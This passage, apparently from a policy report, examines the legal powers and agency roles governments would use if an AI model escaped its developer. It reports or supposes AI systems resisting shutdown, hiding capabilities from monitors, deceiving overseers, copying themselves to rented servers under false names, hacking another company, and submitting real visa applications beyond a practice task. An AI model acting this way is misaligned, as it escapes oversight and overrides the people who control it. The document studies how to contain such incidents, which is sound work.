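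Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and least when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided. Where Congress has done neither, the outcome may depend on circumstances. Restrictions in existing law could bring a shutdown order closer to the weakest category. If Congress allowed the President to close wired networks only when war threatens, closing one in peacetime looks like something Congress chose not to allow.

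A president could reasonably reply that stopping an attack that has killed 26 people differs from preventing a labour strike, and that in the *Prize Cases* (1863) the Supreme Court accepted that a president may meet an armed attack without waiting for Congress. This argument is most persuasive for a short order aimed at machines taking part in an attack. It weakens as the order extends to clean data centres or lasts for months.

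Courts may also act more slowly than an escaped model. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after his order, and the Supreme Court did so after 55 days. If a president had the Virginia data centre switched off tonight, the shutdown might be over before any judge ruled. *Youngstown* would then do more to deter a long seizure than to prevent a brief shutdown. It could still matter on the first night if the company refused to obey an order it thought unlawful.

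If the government does have the power, it may still have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The courts have been more willing to order payment when the government uses a business than when it closes one:

- In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had taken control of a coal mine to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court made it pay for losses it had caused.
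- In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close during the Second World War so that their workers and equipment could go elsewhere. The owners received nothing, because the government had not taken possession of the mines.
- In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the army had destroyed oil depots in Manila as Japanese forces approached. The Court denied compensation for the destroyed depots.

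If courts followed these cases, keeping a data centre shut down would probably cost the government less than running defensive AI there. Section 706 follows the same pattern, since it promises compensation for facilities the government uses or controls. This would give officials an awkward financial incentive to choose a shutdown over an AI-enabled defence. It would also be hard on a company whose unaffected data centre is closed as a precaution, although Congress could vote to compensate it. All three precedents concern wartime measures, and a court might treat a peacetime order differently.

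### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a specific power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that Lieu argued companies had no legal obligation to keep a way to shut down their own systems.

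The bill would create that obligation. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the company would carry it out itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal kill switch.

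A covered incident must take place outside structured testing and meet one of four descriptions:

1. The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
3. It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

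Only the second description requires any harm. That makes sense for an escape, since the best time to stop a model is before it has hurt anyone, but it also gives the government wide discretion. An AI system that wiped a company's database against instructions might qualify under the fourth description, although Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control. Even the damage threshold in the second description is a fourteenth of the $1.4 billion at which their middle category begins. Preventing overreaction would therefore depend on the proportionality requirement.

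After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could verify compliance by audit or inspection. Without the requirement to preserve the weights, a panicked developer might delete the best evidence of why the model escaped.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to keep obeying in the meantime. No answer after five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. This keeps a court case from delaying an urgent shutdown, but a company could lose several days of business to a mistaken order before anyone independent looked at it.

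#### The data centre that the bill might miss

The bill may not apply to the Virginia data centre. It covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also operate the system or something built on it, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The cloud company in the example did not develop the escaped model and might not sell access to it. If it doesn't sell access, the Secretary couldn't use the bill to order it to do anything. The bill would bind the developer, but the developer couldn't switch off a copy on someone else's machines.

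The revenue test is also hard to apply to a newly trained model, which may be the developer's most capable but earned nothing last year. The company would be covered if officials counted revenue from its earlier models as revenue from the same technology, but the text doesn't settle that. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, and would be wise to do so before an emergency.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in that inspired it. The incident began in an internal test, and one of the models had not been released. Lieu's side could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, one type of test under its testing exception, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company's live systems. But the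 exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. Since testing is a likely time for an escape, a clearer rule would end the exception as soon as the model left the test environment.

Enforcement also has gaps. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. If it earned more than that a year from a model, it would lose more revenue by shutting the model down than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could also ask a court to compel the company to obey, which would probably worry it more than the fine.

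Under a smaller provision that may matter more in practice, a technical defect that leads to a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might discover during an escape that its shutdown mechanism didn't work, and have a month to repair it without having broken the law. The bill provides for audits and inspections only after an emergency order, although the department would also have general powers to investigate and demand documents. An explicit duty to test the mechanism beforehand would close much of this gap.

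### Whether Congress should create the power

People who think existing powers and voluntary cooperation are enough can cite the June order, in which officials used an existing law to restrict two models by letter and the company complied. The United States has no single comprehensive federal AI law, and federal policy also relies on cooperation. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, established a policy of working with the private sector to secure information systems.

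Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But he told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately to resolve a cyber intrusion. He thinks officials are far more likely to use it wrongly or create unforeseen problems. He also worries that companies would only meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing to be safer.

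Thierer's doubt about speed is reasonable for a department that would have to establish which company's model was responsible before issuing an order. It is a less persuasive argument against requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, since they could use it without waiting for the department. His warning about minimum standards also assumes that companies would otherwise compete to build better mechanisms, while Lieu complains that nothing obliges them to build one at all.

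Supporters of a specific power argue that improvising is dangerous even when it succeeds. In Rozenshtein's view, as Small Wars Journal summarises it, the June order showed how much Washington can do to frontier AI in the name of national security, although officials have no consistent rules for when to act or what test to apply. This is the best argument for legislation, because it should appeal both to people who fear the government and to people who fear AI. A statute with a defined trigger and a right of appeal could restrain officials who now choose whichever old law fits. But Congress would also have to limit the older powers, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves in place.

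The legal research group LawAI takes a related position, which it calls "radical optionality". It wants governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the institutions and legal authorities they would need to respond well later. An emergency power that officials rarely use fits this idea because, until they invoke it, it costs companies little beyond keeping the shutdown mechanism ready.

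Civil-liberties concerns, which some of RAND's players shared, focus on that day. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the Trump administration's control over when to use the power as a catch in the AI Kill Switch Act. A government could order a model offline because it disliked the company or the model's answers, and justify the order by claiming that the model had an unintended goal. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic makes this worry plausible. The bill's report to Congress and court review would expose such an order, but only after the company had obeyed it.

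A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that concentrated authority invites political or commercial abuse, but that authority spread too widely becomes useless when it is needed. One option is to let a single official issue a 48-hour order and require a court to approve any extension. The government could then act quickly, and a politically motivated shutdown would need a judge's approval to continue beyond 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such time limit.

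The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* raises a security objection. It compares the bill to a 1990s proposal for an encryption chip with built-in government access, and argues that mandatory switches would threaten critical infrastructure. Attackers would want to control a mechanism that could turn off a model used by hospitals and power companies. But the comparison is imperfect, because the House bill leaves the mechanism with the company and gives the government no key. Any company that hosts a model already has staff who can stop it. The danger would grow if the law led companies to build one remote command that stopped everything at once.

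*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Lisa Klaassen, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies fairly well who would use it. The bill's grounds for a shutdown are broad, and the shutdown wouldn't cover machines that the developer doesn't control.

Governments could decide these questions before a crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government write formal plans for specific AI risks, possibly with "red lines" that would activate them, and hold regular drills. It considers loss of control alongside theft of a model and its misuse for biological weapons. If a plan named the legal power for each step, with a draft order ready to sign, officials could find out in a drill that a power didn't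 cover the machines they needed to shut down or seize. RAND could try this simply by adding a government lawyer to its Principals Committee.

### Where the bills stand

Congress had not granted any of these powers by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress began on 3 January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

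Other proposals give the government different amounts of control:

- **AI Emergency Button Act.** Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate to speed the bill through by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul blocked him, as described in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
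- **A Senate draft on model releases.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.
- **Bills from Senators Sanders and Hawley.** Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley has a separate AI safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either.

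Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The House bill's cost and revenue tests would exclude most software like Paul's example. The Senate never voted on the substance of Kennedy's bill, so his failed request is little evidence of whether Congress opposes such a power. A court applying Jackson's test should probably treat it as congressional silence.

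The midterm elections made legislation more likely but not certain. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democrats elected Lieu as chair of their caucus, and Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

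Not all business leaders oppose such powers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. Halting deployment would be easier than recalling an escaped copy, but it would come too late for a model that escaped before release.

California may act sooner. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a plan that Governor Gavin Newsom presented would let the state order a dangerous model shut down, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. The developer would be the first responsible for containing the problem, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer couldn't or wouldn't act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

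The California plan is better suited to an escape than the House bill is, in two ways. Companies would have to prepare their shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. However, according to the plan, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. A state order also might not bind a data centre in Virginia, and would not bind one in Finland.

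### European and British powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. This power wasn't designed for an emergency that unfolds overnight. A provider that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

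The process suits a dangerous product better than an escape in progress. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can demand that the provider reduce a serious risk only after an evaluation has found grounds for concern. The measures also bind only the provider. If the example data centre were in Frankfurt, the Commission could tell the American developer to withdraw its model from the European market, but the escaped copy would keep running. Officials would need German law, or the cloud company's help, to act at the data centre itself.

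Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 doesn't mention AI, but it lets the government make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy, money, water, health services or communications. The regulations can allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed, with or without compensation. A minister could therefore probably order a cloud company to switch off a data centre in London at short notice.

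The Act allows emergency regulations only if the need is urgent, existing law would be too slow or might be too weak, and the measures are proportionate to the emergency. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No offence the regulations create can carry more than three months in prison. British governments have been reluctant to use these powers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament instead.

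In the first turn of RAND's exercise, this kind of law would have an advantage over section 706 and IEEPA. British ministers would have to show that an emergency existed and that their measures fitted it, but they could switch off the data centre before investigators had established whether China, terrorists or an escaped model had caused the emergency. Their order would not apply abroad, however, so shutting down a copy in Virginia would still depend on American law.

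## Who is in charge

A legal power is useful only if an official knows it is their job to use it. In the United States, that official could be the President, the Homeland Security Secretary or a judge, depending on which law applies. Published accounts of exercises contain little about who would run the response to an escaped model. They provide stronger evidence that the government lacks a plan than that officials would disagree about who should lead.

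### A simulation with no manual

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation that the think tank ran in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a technology symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Players heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. Later information added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

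Some players represented US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign governments, including China's. They had to decide how much to trust the intelligence, how to contain the system, what response would be proportionate, and which actions would be legal and ethical.

Players in the Washington simulation had different priorities and had to coordinate between organisations, so they could have argued over who was in charge. RAND's design settles that question before the first turn by seating everyone on one committee chaired by the National Security Advisor. The Institute for Security and Technology doesn't report who took charge in the Washington simulation, whether anyone objected, what the teams decided or how many of the players were officials.

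The best evidence in its account is a remark by one attendee, Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He added that writing a plan to cover every threat seemed impossible. If he is right about that, choosing a leader in advance matters even more, because a government can choose who will decide without knowing what the decision will be.

RAND's players also asked for response plans that they didn't have. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, and warned that AI agents might fail faster than people could respond. The workshop was a discussion of standards rather than a rehearsal. One can reasonably infer from these accounts that it would be unclear who was in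 charge during a real escape, but none of them describes a dispute over this in detail.

### An escape that has harmed no one

A quiet escape is a better test of the rules about who is in charge than one in which the model has killed people, because the President would take over after a deadly escape regardless of the rules.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has copied itself into the Virginia data centre described in the legal example. The model rented the machines under an invented name and paid with money it earned from small online jobs, which it is still doing. Nobody told it to leave, investigators can find no foreign sponsor, and it has harmed no one. The developer doesn't know whether there are other copies.

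*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case from 2026 with some of the same features. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had never compromised its systems. Nobody had hacked the model, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that it copied itself anywhere.

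NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer, so the Virginia escape would count. The document distinguishes control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information.

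An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding a command in text the model was reading. The developer may not know on Monday whether that happened. If the choice of lead agency depended on whether an attacker was involved, officials would have the same problem as RAND's players, who had to act before they knew who was responsible.

### The arrangement for cyberattacks

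The US government already has a way to divide up the response to a cyberattack. President Obama set it out in 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41, which gives three federal bodies different jobs:

- **The FBI**, acting for the Justice Department, investigates, establishes who is responsible and tries to disrupt the threat.
- **CISA**, acting for Homeland Security, helps victims protect and repair their systems, and looks for others at risk.
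- **The Office of the Director of National Intelligence** coordinates intelligence about the threat.

The organisation under attack manages its own response alongside the agencies. If an incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies can form a Unified Coordination Group. The group doesn't command anyone, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise.

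The main advantage of this arrangement is that officials have used it before. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed such a group in December 2020 after the SolarWinds attack. In an escape, responders could save hours by calling people they already know. The arrangement also fits federal policy. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's slides *AI Incident Management* (2026), calls for adding AI incidents to existing response doctrine.

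However, the directive assumes an attacker and a victim. In the Virginia escape, the FBI has no human suspect. CISA has a developer whose weights have left its servers and a cloud company whose customer is paying its bills. The intelligence agencies have no foreign government to investigate. All three could help, but each could reasonably decide that the matter was not urgent or belonged to another. A model doing odd jobs may not meet the test of likely harm either. Two agencies could still ask for a coordination group, but only if they were worried enough.

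Earlier federal preparation concentrated on attacks against AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a slide deck for the NIST workshop, lists several roles that AI can play in an incident. Only the role of victim or target fits NIST's working definition, which a CISA playbook shares. CISA's 2024 tabletop exercise had the same focus. MeriTalk reports that NIST is now considering adding a second part to its main incident guide to cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

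The gap may not be hard to close. The FBI's job of disrupting threats seems broad enough to include searching for copies of a model, and a president could explicitly assign the bureau that search even when there is no human suspect. This wouldn't give the FBI new legal powers, but an agent who took the developer's call would at least know that the search was the bureau's responsibility.

### Control from the White House

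Some decisions would be beyond the authority of any of these agencies. The FBI might want to leave the Virginia copy running for a day to see whether it contacts other copies, while CISA might want it shut off immediately. Neither can overrule the other, and neither can decide whether to warn Beijing or cut off the hospitals and banks that use the same building. The White House can settle such disputes, which is the best reason to put it in charge. RAND's 1995 cyberattack exercises led to a similar recommendation.

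But the White House has few technical staff and many other crises to handle. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, or nearly two a week. The executive at the security company Mitiga who wrote the article thinks the real number is probably above 80, though he has a commercial interest in the problem. Even at the lower figure, the National Security Advisor could not convene a meeting for every case.

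Someone more junior would therefore have to choose which cases reach the White House. In the Virginia escape, that person would hear that a model had rented some computers and was doing odd jobs, and might well wait for something worse. The decision could take up the hours when there were the fewest copies to find, and whoever made it would in practice be in charge during that time. White House control doesn't solve this problem unless the person choosing the cases understands them.

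A developer may also hesitate to call if it has recently had a political dispute with the administration, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. A career official at the FBI or CISA might be easier to approach, though the developer would have to assume that the White House would soon hear about the call.

### A separate body for AI emergencies

Specialists in AI models would be less likely to dismiss the Virginia escape, because they would see that a model earning money can rent more machines and that a copy which has done no harm so far is not necessarily safe. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government set up an AI emergency preparedness unit with this kind of expertise. It would forecast which capabilities might threaten security, coordinate with other departments, and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

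This unit would raise the alarm but not command the response. Running a response takes investigators, contacts at cloud companies and people who can clean infected machines. The FBI and CISA already have these, but the unit would not, so it would have to persuade those agencies to act. In the Virginia case, it might recognise the danger first and then spend Monday afternoon asking the FBI to apply for a warrant.

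The AI body would also need rules about which emergencies it should lead. If criminals used AI agents to attack a water plant, CISA would have a strong claim to lead. If the agents then continued on their own after the criminals' arrest, the AI body would also have a strong claim. More and more cyberattacks will probably involve AI, so a unit that took charge of all of them would duplicate CISA's work.

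The government might also neglect a unit that handles only rare emergencies. Wasil and colleagues point to the White House's pandemic office as an existing model for preparedness. Congress created that office after COVID-19, but the press reported in 2025 that it had almost no staff. An AI unit might survive longer inside an agency with daily work, although its staff would then spend most of their time on other things.

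### The developer in the lead

Companies already lead the response in practice when an AI agent misbehaves during testing. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and they would carry out most of its ten voluntary practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these organisations should shut down the affected activity automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the weights and logs. Before restarting, they should rebuild from verified versions and check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident.

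The developer can act faster than any federal agency could, because it knows how the model works, has staff on duty and can search its own records without a warrant. In the Virginia escape, it might also get the fastest result, because the cloud company could probably close an account opened under a false name as soon as the developer explained the problem.

The US government similarly depended on BP during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. BP owned the well and had the equipment to work a mile below the surface, so the Coast Guard supervised the company instead of replacing it. This kept the experts at work, but officials had to rely on BP for information about a disaster that the company had an incentive to play down.

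An AI developer would have the same conflict of interest and might describe an escape as a minor testing fault, particularly if it was about to release the model. Under the federal guidance, people should verify the key facts and models from other families should cross-check them. This is only a partial remedy because the developer would organise both checks. An independent inspector would be more convincing.

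The developer's power is also limited. It can ask the Virginia company to close one account, but it can't make every other cloud company search for copies. TechRadar reports that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The guidance gives these parties little advice on what to do themselves, but it does ask developers to notify them and share timelines and transcripts, so TechRadar somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that the guidance leaves them exposed.

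The developer should probably lead while the model runs only on machines the developer controls, and the FBI should probably lead once a copy is running anywhere else. The developer would keep advising, and the White House would settle disputes. This rule depends on where the model is, which a developer may be able to establish on the first morning. It doesn't require anyone to know the model's motive, find a foreign sponsor or wait for harm. On Monday in Virginia, it would put the FBI in charge immediately. The FBI would need much more AI expertise to do the job well. The rule would also be harder to apply if nobody could tell whether a copy existed.

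### What two preparedness studies recommend

The 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues was an early attempt to work out what the government would need. In its scenario, a company uses a new AI system to automate its AI research. Tests suggest the system is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety team fears it may soon break out. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to contact.

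Much of the paper's advice is therefore about noticing trouble early. It recommends regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants, and specialists trained to recognise an AI emergency would answer at least one government hotline. For the first 48 hours after a warning, the paper suggests halting further development of the system, securing its weights, and bringing together AI and national security experts.

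These steps suit a model that is still in the laboratory. Securing the developer's weights would do little about the Virginia copy, since the paper accepts that nobody can "unrelease" weights once they have spread. The paper also assigns the steps to the federal government as a whole, and recommends dividing duties between agencies more clearly because an AI emergency could cross their usual boundaries. Even for the interviews, it mentions two possible agencies, the US AI Safety Institute and CISA.

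According to the paper, the United States would probably take national control of AI development after such an emergency. That would considerably change the question of who is in charge, because the government would then be the developer. It would know more about the model, but it would also have a developer's reasons to hide mistakes.

A year later, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers had no common way to analyse the risk and did not agree on its best warning signs. Detection depends mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently when tested. Openly available models are even harder to monitor because anyone can run or change them.

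The study's recommendations cover similar ground to the earlier paper's but give developers a larger part:

| Problem | Developers and researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Build better standard tests | Agree on a definition and criteria with developers; share information; track computing resources |
| Escalation | Write protocols for raising the alarm and practise them | Consider mandatory reporting; protect employees who come forward |
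| Containment | Prepare fast, flexible measures and study new ones | Strengthen the security of model weights and algorithms |

Somani and colleagues want developers, AI safety institutes and government departments to coordinate more closely, both across sectors and internationally. The published summary doesn't say which department should lead. That is understandable in advice that more than one government might use, but each government still has to decide who leads, which is the hardest part of coordination.

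They also found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which also troubled players in RAND's European exercises. There was still no clear threshold in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to establish severity scores for control incidents, but list those scores among the areas for future work. A developer that follows the advice will have to write its own scale, so two companies could rate the Virginia escape quite differently.

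### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three others: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

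The force's known duties are mostly to coordinate, review and recommend, although its name suggests an operational unit. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the force will review how agencies learn of AI incidents and suggest ways to strengthen the response under existing authorities. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says Clayton is responsible for developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Such plans would begin to fill the gap that Huang described.

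The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Attendees didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

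The force has nevertheless spoken to companies as though it could give them orders. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but they have announced no penalty. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter only proposes examining whether the law should require companies to notify the government. The article also quotes Representative Lori Trahan's criticism that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

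A company might still obey the force, because the Vice President and the Defense Secretary are members and its leaders keep the powers of their other offices. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate businesses. The force could also bring a dispute between agencies to the President within minutes. It may therefore become a form of White House control in practice, even if nobody has formally given it command.

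Clayton's main office, intelligence director, gives him a part in the existing cyber arrangement but is of limited use in a quiet escape. Much of the intelligence community works on foreign threats and faces tight legal limits inside the United States. Few cases would leave him less to contribute as intelligence director than an American model in Virginia with no foreign sponsor. The FBI and CISA would probably do most of the work, and none of the force's four leaders runs either agency.

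Other federal bodies have also taken up parts of the problem, and the table sets out what each might do about the Virginia copy.

| Body | Its job | What it could do in the Virginia escape |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates AI policy and plans responses | Call agencies together, but has no announced power to order a search |
| Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force | Coordinates investigations involving AI and deals with Clayton's force | Help the FBI decide which office investigates |
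| CISA | Receives legally required cyber incident reports and helps victims | Assist the cloud company and warn others |
| NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre | Receive voluntary reports of control incidents | Give technical advice |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises the President on cyber policy | Help settle differences between agencies |

The Justice Department announced its task force, which includes FBI representatives, on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force is supposed to protect against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies breaking the law. That list doesn't include a model acting without instructions. Prosecutors could interpret their role more widely, but the wording repeats the older directive's assumption that there is a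 culprit.

The division of responsibility could become more complicated if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown. Warnings from companies might then arrive through the incident-reporting system that Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing, while the intelligence director might coordinate the response. This could work if the three offices shared information quickly and had practised doing so, but each handover would take time.

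The established cyber agencies meanwhile continue to handle urgent technical questions. On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about discoveries by AI companies that affect some of the encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed the danger with the companies and found no immediate, widespread threat. The episode shows that these agencies can work with developers on a sensitive AI problem and agree on a public position. But it concerned what AI models can discover, not a model out of control, so it gives little indication of who would lead in an escape.

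### Britain's lead departments

The British government assigns emergencies by subject. Each major risk has a lead government department, which plans for it and runs the central response if it happens. The Home Office, for instance, leads on terrorism. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, is responsible for settling the question.

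Larger emergencies go to COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. Its membership changes with the emergency. British guidance distinguishes three levels:

1. In a significant emergency, the lead department usually manages the response without COBR.
2. In a serious one, COBR coordinates several departments, normally with the lead department's minister in the chair.
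3. In a catastrophic one, the Prime Minister would be expected to direct the response through COBR.

COBR has no special legal powers of its own. The ministers who attend use the powers they already have or make emergency regulations.

For the quiet escape, the British system has an advantage over the American one. One department would be responsible from the first morning, before any harm and without a decision to call COBR. Under the American cyber directive, three bodies would each have a separate job, and nobody would be responsible for the whole response.

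Which British department would lead is less certain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has the strongest claim, because it oversees the government's AI Security Institute and policy on data centres. But the Home Office would also have a claim if a person had released the model, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, would provide much of the technical help. The Cabinet Office could quickly choose the lead department once it knew about the escape.

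The lead-department system also copes badly with emergencies that affect many sectors at once. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office take over preparation for such "whole-system" emergencies from lead departments. An escaped model that disrupted hospitals, banks and power plants would be an emergency of this kind, and a science department would struggle to direct the other departments.

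COBR can bring more senior people into a response, but only if they attend. The health secretary chaired its first five meetings on COVID-19 in early 2020, and the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair one until 2 March. An escape could also get little political attention at first, with far less time before there were too many copies to manage. British ministers could reduce the delay by deciding beforehand to refer any case of a copy running outside its developer's control straight to COBR, even if the copy has harmed no one.

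## What developers tell governments, and when

Nobody in government can lead a response until someone reports that a model has escaped. The developer will usually have to do this, because it trained the model and holds the records of the model's actions. Officials therefore depend on the company to notice the escape, call them, and describe it honestly, even when honesty may hurt the company.

### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

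RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that presented serving policymakers with this dependence. RAND published the findings in July 2026. In each of the three exercises, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet, for a total of 45 to 60 participants, compared with 17 current or former officials in Robot Insurgency. The organisers used the same "Day After" method, with two turns.

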